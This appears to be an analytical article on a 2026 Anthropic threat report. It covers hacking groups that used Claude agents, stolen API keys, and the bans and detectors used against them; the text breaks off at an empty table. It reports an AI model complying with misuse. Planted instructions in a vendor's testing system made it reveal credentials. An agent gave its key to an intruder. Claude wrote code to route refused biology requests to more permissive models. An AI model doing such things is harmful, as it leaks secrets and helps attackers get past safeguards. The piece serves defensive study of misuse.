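The team ran several projects at once, using shared tools and servers. For reconnaissance and for work inside networks, a lead agent divided a job into parts and gave them to many subagents, which worked in parallel. The team saved its target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions in files that agents could load at the start of the next session, so an agent could continue a campaign without anyone explaining it again.

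In one project, agents looked for flaws in the software of firewalls and similar network appliances. They examined it with a decompiler, which turns a compiled program into something closer to readable source code. They then wrote code to exploit each suspected flaw, tested it on a copy of the product in the team's laboratory and revised it until it worked. In one month, one workflow produced more than a dozen possible "zero-days", flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about.

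A possible flaw may turn out to be harmless or already known. But the team's laboratory tests confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the team also built working exploits for several families of appliances. Anthropic doesn't name the products or say how many of the flaws their manufacturers have confirmed.

Another project gathered published information. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule and collected material from social media accounts and chosen websites, including public American military and government pages such as contract notices. Other software summarised and scored the results in the style of intelligence reports and delivered them through a portal. Most of this resembles ordinary media monitoring, but the agents also bypassed measures that websites use to block automated visitors.

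### Foreign targets and Chinese victims

GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations around the world, but Anthropic found that its operators took an active part only in intrusions against victims in China. They typically did so after an automated workflow had found a way in or the team had obtained a weak or stolen password. Claude then mapped the internal network, collected more credentials and data, and used them to reach the next machine.

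The team also tried to exploit appliances belonging to several foreign governments, and it retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If the hands-on work really was limited to China, an automated workflow presumably retrieved those records, but Anthropic doesn't explain how.

It is also unclear why people collecting intelligence of interest to the Chinese state would break into Chinese companies. They may have been practising or trying to make money, or different members may have been pursuing separate projects. The team took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company and gained enough access to a retailer's live systems to change them. These targets are at least as consistent with a loose group with several interests as with a disciplined government unit.

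No outside investigation like Microsoft's is available to settle these questions. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows about the misuse in the September report only because Anthropic investigated it. Martin quotes him as warning that companies will stop publishing such findings unless others encourage or require them to continue.

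### Which traces Anthropic used

Anthropic describes much that it could only have learned by closely examining the two groups' activity, but it rarely explains which evidence led to which conclusion. The table separates what Anthropic reports from what is only a reasonable inference.

| Trace | Reported for GTG-20006 | Reported for GTG-10007 | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused instruction files | The operator refined the skills that ran the phishing work | The team saved standing instructions and wrote a skill for decrypting appliance software | Repeated wording helped to connect sessions or accounts |
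| Saved campaign memory | Nothing specific | Files held target lists, stolen credentials and progress | Investigators used the files to put the campaign's events in order; GTG-20006 kept similar notes on detected malware |
| Long runs of similar tool calls | Agents repeatedly modified and rebuilt malware | Thousands of decompiler calls, often one straight after another | GTG-20006's rebuilding left a recognisable cycle of edits and tests |
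| Personal details | A Russian speaker with a known handle | Likely home city, university course, internship and job interviews | Some of these details came from prompts or files sent to Claude |
| Regular timing | Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access | Thirteen collection agents ran on a schedule | Requests arrived at predictable times even when no person was active |

Instruction files are useful to investigators because people reuse them. In the influence chapter, Anthropic describes files that actors reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The report rarely draws conclusions from such material, but in the Central African propaganda case, investigators concluded from reused templates and standing instructions that the operator had done most of the planning before sending Claude any prompts. Similarly, in a hacking case, a distinctive file that appears under two accounts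 would suggest that the same person or team is behind both. The evidence is weaker if the file came from a public collection, since strangers could have downloaded the same one.

A saved memory file may be the most revealing trace. It can list in one place the targets, the passwords obtained and the remaining tasks, which investigators would otherwise have to piece together from scattered commands. It can also help them decide which victims to warn first. But a target's name on the list doesn't prove that anyone broke in, so investigators would still have to look for matching command output.

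Long runs of tool calls show what kind of work an account is doing, but an honest researcher looking for flaws in a firewall would also make thousands of decompiler calls. GTG-10007's activity looks criminal because the same team was trying to break into government appliances of the kind it was studying.

Personal details can identify an individual, which technical traces seldom do. A student might use the same account for hacking and for help with a job application, which would give an investigator a university, a former employer and an interview date. Anthropic doesn't say that this happened, and it could also have found the students through account records or public profiles. An attacker could easily fake a single detail, for example by writing prompts in another language, but a consistent set of details spread over months of otherwise ordinary use would be much harder to invent.

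### How much ran without a person

The cases in the September report range widely in autonomy. Some actors only asked Claude for help writing malware. Others, such as Anthropic's example GTG-20006, had it carry out an intrusion while a person chose each target. In the most autonomous cases, agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, or ran on a schedule with none, as GTG-10007's collection agents did.

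These levels fit individual tasks better than whole groups. GTG-20006 also had scheduled jobs that copied victims' files without supervision, while people in GTG-10007 took part in the break-ins in China. A single percentage for a whole operation would hide these differences, and Anthropic doesn't give one for either group. It did give one for GTG-1002, which outside researchers disputed, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

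The first of Anthropic's two caveats to its claims about autonomy is that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to target, what to do with the results and how to make money from them. This is broadly true of both espionage groups, but GTG-10007 partly automated its choice of targets. People set the direction, starting with sectors of interest, but the findings of each scan automatically added targets to the next, so the software increasingly selected which organisations and machines to examine.

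The second caveat is that an operation's autonomy doesn't determine its severity. Automation lets an attacker work faster, at lower cost and against more victims, but the harm also depends on what the attacker reaches and does with it. GTG-10007's thirteen collection agents ran without anyone present, yet much of what they gathered was already public. By contrast, GTG-20006 chose its targets by hand, and the compromise of one exposed the identity records of more than 300,000 people.

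## Stopping attackers who use stolen keys

Once investigators identify who ran an operation, Anthropic can ban the accounts the attackers used. This works poorly against an attacker with a stolen API key, because banning the victim's account cuts off an innocent company, and the attacker can switch to another company's key.

The victim has to pay for what the attacker uses, and the bill can be large. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small software company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. In February 2026, someone used its key to run up more than $82,000 in charges in about two days. When the article appeared in March, the company had asked Google for relief but had not received any.

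The thief's requests are also mixed in with the owner's. If forty programmers share a key and a thief uses it too, a summary of the account will show a lot of ordinary programming and a little security work, as it would for many honest companies.

### What a thief gains

Anthropic writes that a thief can sell stolen AI credentials, use them to get computing power at someone else's expense, and hide their own identity, because the activity appears under the owner's name.

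Brokers often sell the keys to unauthorised resellers, who use each one until its allowance runs out. Other buyers want them for hacking. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

Stolen computing power can be worth a lot, since agents that run for days process huge amounts of text. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed that a thief had used one of its keys for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits. METR doesn't name the company whose models the thief used.

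Cover is the most important advantage a stolen key gives an attacker trying to avoid detection. That cover is only partial, because the key hides the attacker's own account but not what the attacker is working on. For example, one member of GTG-50014 used a victim's key to keep building a personal criminal business, which probably made it easier to connect the thefts to that person.

### Four groups that stole access

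The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in GTG-50014 used their own tools but shared the same general approach. One French-speaking affiliate ran ten rented cloud servers that downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps, took them apart and searched the code for passwords and keys developers had left in it. The servers sent any that still worked straight to a group on the messaging service Telegram. A second system collected access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Most of the confirmed break-ins that Anthropic links to this affiliate began with credentials from these two systems.

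The affiliates also stole their targets' AI keys, in several cases from the targets' software suppliers. They used one of these keys for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service, continued an attack on a nonprofit and worked on a shop that sold stolen payment card records.

Some of the group's other thefts were much larger. It took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. An affiliate who specialised in suppliers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic couldn't have revoked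 these tokens because they were for Microsoft's cloud login service, not for Claude.

GTG-50029, the lone French-speaking hacktivist, depended even more on stolen keys. In the spring of 2026, this person wrote a program that searched public containers (packages of ready-to-run software) for exposed AI keys and checked which ones worked. The program then spread requests across the working keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic.

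The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, so Anthropic may have had no account belonging to the hacktivist to ban. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The stolen material included records of political party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined this material with data from older leaks and published a search service on the dark web that let anyone search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

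Before GTG-50020 targeted AI companies, it took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It then planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which revealed its credentials, including keys for several AI providers. The group switched to the stolen keys automatically and used them to continue attacking the vendor and other targets.

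GTG-50020 then used the same servers to attack about thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating a method that had already worked and changing it slightly for each target. This was part of its failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. METR describes a similar campaign against its own systems in early May 2026. Those hackers relied heavily on agents to look for weaknesses, and seemed to want money and possibly access to the most advanced models. Neither METR nor Anthropic has publicly connected the two campaigns.

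GTG-50021 got keys from its own customers. The group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them also stole their Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

Anthropic says that GTG-50014 and GTG-50020 stole keys from its customers' systems without breaking into its own. No outside investigator has confirmed this, but it fits the other two cases, in which the hacktivist searched public software for keys and the fake reseller stole them from its customers' computers. It also means that Anthropic can't solve the problem alone, since it doesn't control most of the places where thieves find keys.

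### Finding exposed keys first

The simplest defence is to find an exposed key before a thief does. In August 2024, GitHub began searching public code on its site for Anthropic keys (GitHub, 2024). When it finds one, it notifies Anthropic, which automatically deactivates the key and emails the user. This protects people who don't know they have exposed a key.

But GitHub's public search covers only one of the places where keys leak. Companies have to arrange scans of their private code themselves, and the public search doesn't include Android apps, published containers or a supplier's servers, where the groups in the September report found many of their credentials. Anthropic's published advice on keys doesn't mention a comparable search of app stores. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to such a search, since a single criminal searched 1.8 million apps with ten servers.

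App developers can avoid the problem by leaving keys out of their apps. An app can send its requests to Claude through the developer's own server, which holds the key. Anthropic's *Authentication* also describes App Attest, an alternative in which Apple's systems confirm that an app is genuine and Anthropic then gives the device a temporary token. App Attest works for iPhone, iPad and Mac apps, so it wouldn't have helped the Android developers whose apps GTG-50014 searched.

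### Noticing a change in a key's use

If a thief gets a key anyway, Anthropic or the company it was stolen from has to notice the misuse. Anthropic can usually read the requests, but it may not know whether a change in them comes from a new project at the company. The company would know, but it may look only at its monthly bill.

A sudden rise in spending is an obvious warning sign for a small company with steady usage. The Mexican developers' bill was about 455 times their usual monthly cost. For a heavy user, the same amount might not stand out. METR regularly runs tests that use enormous numbers of tokens and produce strange errors, so its staff were used to both. Its internal dashboard also didn't show everyone when requests were exceeding the permitted rate. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert anyone.

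Using separate keys helps companies spot changes in how each key is used. A scan of another company's network is plainly out of place under a key that only the customer service chatbot uses, but harder to spot under one that the whole engineering department shares. Claude Code already creates a separate key for each person who signs in with an account on Anthropic's developer platform, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*.

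Separate keys help less against someone like GTG-50029, who spread the work across many owners' keys, so each owner might see only a small rise in usage. Anthropic has a better chance of detecting this kind of theft because it can compare activity across customers and notice the same unusual task under several unrelated keys.

A company can also restrict where its requests come from. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* explains how administrators on Enterprise plans can list approved network addresses. Anthropic then blocks requests from any other address, so a thief who copied a key out of an app could not use it from their own network. The list does not stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the company's network, and it is hard to maintain if staff work from many places.

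### Revoking the key and warning its owner

Either the company or Anthropic can stop a key from working. In its account settings, the company can disable the key and re-enable it later, or delete it permanently. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* recommends deleting a key immediately if its owner suspects it was stolen.

Revoking a stolen key ends access through that key, but it doesn't fix the weakness that let the thief take it. At METR, a researcher had put an agent on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the app's login check left the server open to the internet for several days. The thief asked the agent for its key and got it, then installed a separate way to log in to the server. If METR had only replaced the key, the thief could have returned for the new one. METR shut the server down, replaced every credential on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop.

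Some attackers prepare for victims to revoke stolen keys. Anthropic found that the ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials inside victims' accounts so they could get back in after the victims replaced the old ones. The report also describes a fake AI service whose credential-stealing program kept running on customers' computers and collected the new login when a customer reset a stolen one.

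A thief may not need an API key. *Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes malware that takes over a user's logged-in Claude session. The thief can then use up the victim's paid allowance without knowing the password. Replacing an API key won't end that session, so the user also has to remove the malware and log out everywhere.

A warning has to reach someone who can find the leak, and that isn't always the key's owner. If the thief took the key from a supplier, the owner may search its own systems and find nothing wrong. Secure Blink (2026) reports that in May 2026 Braintrust, which provides tools for testing AI systems, told all its customers to replace any keys they had stored with it after someone broke into one of its cloud accounts. At that point, it had confirmed an effect on only one customer. The broad warning made extra work for customers whose keys were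 probably safe, but Braintrust couldn't be sure which keys the intruder had seen.

Anthropic says it worked with victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates to limit the damage. It doesn't say how soon it warned them, or whether it told the owners of the keys that GTG-50029 used. A warning emailed to the employee who created a key might also reach nobody, because some older Anthropic keys belong to a workspace and keep working after that employee has left. Anthropic now recommends keys tied to a particular user or to a service account (an identity for a piece of software). These keys stop working when the customer removes that user or account.

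### Credentials that expire quickly

A company that doesn't notice a theft can still limit how long the thief benefits by using credentials that soon expire. Customers choose an expiry date when they create an ordinary key, but they can choose "never" unless their organisation has set a maximum. Other types of credential expire much sooner, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes one for customers who use Claude through its platform.

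| Credential | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary API key | Three hours, one day, seven days, 30 days, a custom period, or no limit |
| Short-term key for Claude on AWS | 12 hours by default |
| Federated token | One hour by default, with a range from one minute to 24 hours |
| App Attest token | One hour |

The federated token comes from a system called Workload Identity Federation, which lets a company's software prove its identity without storing an Anthropic key. The company's cloud provider gives the program a signed statement identifying it. The program sends this statement to Anthropic, which verifies the signature and checks the statement against the company's rules. If both checks pass, Anthropic returns a temporary token, which the program sends with each request. The program repeats the process shortly before the token expires.

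Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced on 17 June that Workload Identity Federation was generally available, too late for most of GTG-50029's spring campaign. The system can give each program its own identity and activity record, which makes unusual use easier to trace.

The shorter a credential's lifetime, the less time a thief has to use it. If a thief is equally likely to steal a credential at any point in its life, the thief can use it for half of that life on average. That is 45 days for a key replaced every 90 days, the interval Anthropic suggests in its general advice. It falls to three and a half days with weekly replacement, and to half an hour for a one-hour token.

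Those figures hold only if the thief can't also steal the next credential. An intruder who controls the server where a program runs may be able to request new tokens just as the program does. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* acknowledges that the method is only as secure as the company's identity provider, the service that signs the statements. It also warns that if an old API key is left in a program's settings, the program will use that key instead of the temporary token without alerting anyone. A company could then wrongly believe it had stopped using permanent keys.

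Anthropic has stricter rules for organisations in the Cyber Verification Program. They must replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow static or long-lived keys for Defense Access, and it recommends that members move to federation before then. In its setup instructions for the two higher tiers, it already tells administrators to turn API keys off.

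These rules protect the accounts that would be most useful to an attacker, but not the much larger number of ordinary accounts. General models were enough for the hackers in the September report, and a key that never expires still gives access to those models.

### Limiting the bill

Spending caps limit the victim's losses when the other measures fail. An administrator can cap a workspace's monthly spending and ask for alerts as it nears the cap. Customers who prepay can also be careful with automatic top-ups, which charge their card whenever their credit runs low.

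The thief using METR's key spent an average of about $29,000 worth of credits a day. At that rate, a monthly spending limit of $5,000 would have stopped the thief in a little over four hours. METR couldn't set a limit on that key at the time, but it has since added spending alerts where it can.

A limit gives less protection to the people the thief attacks. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and an attack that short might never reach the limit. A thief with many keys can also stay under every owner's limit. If the thief does use up a company's monthly limit, the company's own software stops working too.

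### Choosing a response

Anthropic doesn't publish rules for choosing between these measures when a key has both honest and criminal users. In a hypothetical case of this kind, a company's programmers share one key and use it during the day to maintain accounting software. Between eleven at night and five in the morning, an agent using the same key scans other organisations' login pages, tries passwords on them and searches the systems it gets into.

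The night work could be innocent if, for example, the company employs security testers in another time zone. But testers would normally work on a few systems whose owners had agreed to the test, and the company could quickly confirm this. Theft is much more likely if the night requests also come from a network that none of the programmers use and concern organisations with no link to the company. An employee might also be working secretly at night, which is a reason to contact the company's security team and not just the person who created the key.

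| Response | Effect on the night user | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Block the harmful requests | Keeps the key and can still send requests that look harmless | Carries on working but pays for the other user's requests |
| Revoke the key | Loses access through this key | Tools that rely on the key stop until someone installs a new one |
| Suspend the organisation | Loses access through every key and login the company has | All work with Claude stops, including any product that depends on it |

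Blocking harmful requests does the least damage to the company, and the automatic safeguards may already be doing some of it. But the thief could still get help with work that looks harmless, such as sorting stolen files. The thief also learns from the blocks that something is wrong, and still has the key.

Revoking the key is better here because the organisations under attack could lose their data before the company's office opens, while the interruption would set the company back by perhaps a morning's work. It is better to disable the key at first than to delete it, so that the company can switch it back on if the night workers turn out to be genuine testers.

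Before anyone disables the key, Anthropic should quickly check whether other customers' keys show the same night-time work. If the thief rotates keys as GTG-50029 did, disabling them all at once would be more effective than disabling them one at a time, which would let the thief switch to another. Leaving the keys active to learn who the thief is would be hard to justify while the thief is breaking into other organisations.

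Suspending the whole organisation makes sense if the thief can create new keys, or if the company itself appears to be running the attack. Otherwise, suspension harms the victim and adds very little protection. If the thief has several keys in one workspace, the company can archive that workspace, which disables every key created for it but can't be undone.

The company should install a new key only after it finds out how the thief got the old one. If the same activity resumes under the new key, the thief probably still has access to the company's systems. Anthropic would then have a stronger reason to suspend the organisation until the company removes the thief's access.

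## Banning accounts and keeping the operators out

In the cyber chapter, Anthropic describes a specific response to only two of the six groups.

| Group | Accounts banned | Monitoring added | Outsiders contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | | | |
| GTG-10007 | Yes | To detect and ban related activity | |
| GTG-50014 | Yes | To detect and disrupt future misuse by the same people | Authorities, industry partners and victims |
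| GTG-50020 | | | |
| GTG-50021 | | | |
| GTG-50029 | | | |

Anthropic may have acted even where a cell is empty, since its general statement about stronger safeguards and shared intelligence covers all six groups. It evidently shared something about GTG-20006, because Microsoft thanked it for helping with the hotel investigation. GTG-50029 used stolen keys, so it may have had no account to ban. The other chapters describe Anthropic's response case by case, so most of the evidence about how well bans work comes from them.

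### What a ban removes and what it leaves

A banned user can no longer send requests to Claude through that account, and agents that depend on the account stop at their next step. The user also loses access to anything stored only on Anthropic's service, such as old conversations and saved instructions.

Someone who uses Claude Code loses less from a ban, because the scaffolding and memory files are usually on their own machines. An agent running under a new account could use GTG-10007's saved files, for example, to resume the campaign. An influence operator whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates kept a master file of instructions on a private platform and reused it across hundreds of sessions.

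Software that operators finished before a ban also keeps working afterward. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban stopped the consultant's design work but not the surveillance. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline. Anthropic writes in its weapons chapter that banning every account it could link to an actor "shut down the whole operation". That seems too strong for this group, which can continue testing without Claude.

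A ban also doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. GTG-20006 used AI to register its own devices inside victims' organisations, which helped it keep access to their accounts. GTG-50029 tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring the website from them would also restore the infection. Only the victims, or people working for them, can undo such changes, and nobody can force a thief to return every copy of a stolen database.

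The operator can also switch to another model. One Chinese defence researcher, who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, was already running a self-hosted model as well. Banning someone like that makes their work slower or worse until they find a replacement as good as Claude.

### Operators who came back

The best-documented case of operators returning involves a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some were virologists, and one project aimed to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks that hid where the requests came from.

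The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers still reached Claude through companies with zero data retention. The operator also changed the platform to route biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

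Alibaba, which was collecting Claude's reasoning to train its own models, had two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second and didn't need to open new accounts.

A single propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind that operation to try again. OpenAI has the same problem. Its tip about the Kenyan propaganda operation concerned someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier misuse.

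None of these cases involved breaking into networks, so they are an uncertain guide to what the six cyber groups did. Anthropic gives no return rate for those groups. Alibaba had good reason to prepare replacement accounts because it needed thousands of them to send up to 3 million requests a day. A hacker may need only one account, which is easier to replace and harder to notice. At least one of the cyber groups, GTG-50020, had automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces, but Anthropic doesn't report that it used this method to get Claude accounts.

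Anthropic also knows only about the returns it recognised. If a hacker came back with a new identity and different tools and nobody noticed, the original ban would look like a success.

### Resellers and their spare accounts

An operator who doesn't want to open another account can buy access from a reseller. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a large market in such access, with prices as low as a tenth of Anthropic's. Some merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and others supply phone numbers and payment cards. The reseller passes customers' requests to Claude through these accounts and tries to replace each account before Anthropic flags it. Most people in the trade handle only one or two of these steps. If Anthropic bans a reseller, the account merchants and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours.

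Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls these networks "hydra clusters", after the mythical monster that grew new heads. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed AI laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

This mixing means that an account no longer identifies one person. One reseller in the September report's biology chapter served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If one of a reseller's customers is a hacker, Anthropic sees the reseller's network address and the hacker's work mixed with other customers' work. Banning the reseller cuts off all its customers for a while, but the hacker can go to another reseller.

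Buying from a reseller also has drawbacks for a hacker. The reseller can keep a copy of everything that passes through, including attack plans and stolen passwords, and may secretly substitute a worse model. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services, in which access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with about 84 per cent through the official service. A hacker who returns this way may get much less help than before.

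### Banning the whole organisation

Closing a reseller's accounts one at a time gives the reseller time to replace them. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts and ban those accounts together. It uses metadata, information about a request other than its content, such as when and from where someone sent it.

In a campaign Anthropic attributed to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, the accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced some of the accounts to individual researchers. So it uses payment records to connect accounts, at least in distillation cases, and could do the same with hackers who pay for their own access.

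Two Chinese surveillance operations in the September report used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's network address. This link is much weaker than a shared payment card because thousands of strangers may use the same exit point. It is a reason to investigate further, but it wouldn't justify a ban by itself.

Even when Anthropic links accounts correctly, it can end up banning some that were never used for harm. It connected nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for attack drones, and the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine makes sense if the same people control them, because they could otherwise move the drone work to one of the eight. The ban would be unfair if one of the accounts belonged to a colleague who shared the team's office but had no part in the project.

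Operators can also spread their work across accounts to limit the effect of a ban. An Iranian hacker who built malware and phishing pages used free accounts in 16 "organisations", each with a single user. Closing one would have left the other 15 open until investigators connected them.

### Recognising an operator's habits

After a ban, Anthropic often builds a detector based on how the operator worked. The propagandist in Bangladesh used a program that always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. Few honest users would ask for exactly that combination, so Anthropic could recognise the program under a new account without knowing who had opened it. The Kenyan operator similarly requested political posts in batches of exactly 50.

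Instruction files that hackers reuse can serve the same purpose. Lessons from banned accounts can also help Anthropic catch people it has never seen before. After studying the 832 accounts it had banned for hacking, Anthropic extended its probes to cover behaviour typical of the most dangerous ones.

These detectors work best while the operator doesn't know what triggers them. An operator can change a batch size in seconds and have a coding agent rewrite a whole program in an afternoon. An operator's aims are harder to change, and GTG-20006 would presumably still want the emails of Ukrainian officials and drone makers after a ban. But a detector based only on interest in Ukrainian drones would flag many journalists and engineers, so it would also need to check for signs of an intrusion.

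### Checking identity documents

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). In the September report, Anthropic gives unauthorised resale and use from an unsupported country as examples of what can trigger a check, and it bans accounts that fail.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users provide the same kinds of documents and selfies as applicants to the Cyber Verification Program. An honest user can fail because of a blurred photo or an expired card, so Anthropic allows several attempts and offers help after that.

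These checks make each new account more expensive, which matters more to resellers who need thousands of accounts than to a hacker who needs one. Qian describes agents who travel to poorer countries and recruit people to pass verification for accounts that someone else will use. The document and the face are both genuine, but they don't belong to the person using the account. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compares a new user's document with those of people it has banned. If it doesn't compare them, a banned person could pass with their own passport.

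A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 allows identity checks on the Free, Pro and Max plans. It doesn't cover Team, Enterprise or API customers, as *New Anthropic Policy* (2026) points out. Anthropic has a separate procedure for verifying businesses, but a thief using a key stolen from a business benefits from any checks that business has already passed.

### Banning at once or watching for longer

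When investigators recognise an operation, they can ban the accounts immediately or leave them open to learn more. Banning immediately matters most when an agent is already inside a victim's network. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, only hours passed between the first access and the mass theft of data. If investigators watched for a day, another organisation could lose its records to attackers using Anthropic's own model.

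By waiting, investigators can learn things they would miss if they banned accounts immediately. In a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which showed Anthropic what MiniMax wanted and how fast it could adapt. Waiting may also give investigators time to find an operator's other accounts and close them all together. If they find only some of the accounts, the operator can switch to the rest, as Alibaba did when it quickly moved to its second pool.

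Unless the customer has zero data retention, investigators can still study an account's stored conversations after Anthropic bans it. Delaying the ban only adds what the user does next, which puts someone at risk. In a distillation case that is mainly Anthropic, which loses more of its model's answers to a competitor, while in a break-in it is mainly people who don't know about the attack and haven't agreed to the delay.

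The case for a short delay is stronger when the attacker has hidden access to a victim's systems. An attacker who is suddenly banned will know that somebody has noticed, and may copy whatever they can before the victim finds out how they got in. If Anthropic warns the victim first, the two can shut the attacker out at the same moment. That works when the attacker is quiet and the victim answers quickly. If a theft is already under way, it is better to ban the account first and warn the victim immediately afterwards.

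Anthropic gives no dates for when it first noticed the six cyber groups or when it acted against them. It may have known about GTG-50029's month-long campaign for most of that month or only for the last day.

### Mistaken bans and appeals

Banning quickly and banning every linked account both increase the risk of punishing the wrong person. Banned users can use a form to ask Anthropic's Safeguards team to review the decision. The latest totals, which Anthropic published in July (Anthropic, 2026), are far higher than those for the two previous half-years (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2026).

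| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These totals cover bans for every reason, including use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic doesn't publish a separate figure for hacking. Many of the 11.4 million accounts may have belonged to resellers, since a single network can use thousands.

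Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans.

The 42,000 overturned bans equal about 0.4 per cent of all bans in the same period, but that isn't the rate of wrongful bans. Some innocent people never appeal, and some appeals probably fail when they should succeed. Fraudulent accounts also lower the percentage, because a reseller who loses 5,000 accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban.

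Identity checks can give honest users a chance to clear themselves before they lose access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company would ask for documents from a small number of people whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*.

A mistaken ban on a whole organisation does more damage. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an April 2026 forum post by alpinisme, describes how about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to find their accounts suspended. Each received an email with a link to an individual appeal form, so the writer first looked for a cause in their own recent activity. The administrators had received no warning either, and the company was still waiting for an answer at least a day later. The post is one unverified report, and it doesn't establish why Anthropic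 suspended the company or whether it was right to. But it illustrates a flaw in the appeal process, because an employee who fills in an individual form may know nothing about what a colleague did.

### What sharing information adds

Victims often need to know what an attacker did to their systems, and Anthropic may have a detailed record of it. GTG-50029 hid a backdoor among one website's font files and tampered with the backups. An administrator who knew this could remove the backdoor and avoid reinstalling it from an infected backup. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether it warned this victim.

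Sometimes an attack on one organisation means that others need to be warned too. One person in the ShinyHunters activity attacked a software provider and took data belonging to thousands of its customers. Anthropic could warn the provider, but only the provider is likely to know who all those customers are and how to reach them.

Governments can seize servers and arrest people, which no AI company can do, and an agency that learns it is a target can change its own behaviour. Anthropic found an Iranian operator using Claude to track American naval forces from public sources. The operator's work included a list of personnel taken from the captions of military photographs, and only the military could change what those captions revealed. Anthropic banned the operator, which stopped the work on Claude, and told government authorities.

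Other AI companies can close the accounts an operator holds with them. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude to hold the conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies for paid staff, and a third model to make profile pictures. If Anthropic had only banned the studio, the rest of the system would have stayed in place, and the studio could have replaced Claude with another model. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had got through their reviews.

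Information from several companies can also make an attribution more reliable. In some of the distillation cases, partners had seen the same people behave the same way on their own services, which supported Anthropic's conclusions about who those people were.

Sharing information also has limits. Anthropic told other AI laboratories and government authorities about the life-science platform, but its operator still came back within days. Lists of network addresses go out of date quickly when attackers use disposable servers, as GTG-20006 did, and attackers can read published lists too. When an attacker runs a downloaded model privately, there is no provider to warn or account to close.

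## What the cases show about the limits of the safeguards

Anthropic stopped six groups of hackers, but that number is weak evidence of how well its safeguards work. An outside reviewer would want to know how many operations the safeguards catch, how early, and how much damage they prevent. The cyber chapter describes the six groups in detail but gives almost none of these figures.

### Four figures a reviewer would need

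| Figure | What a reviewer could learn from it | What Anthropic gives in the cyber chapter |
|---|---|---|
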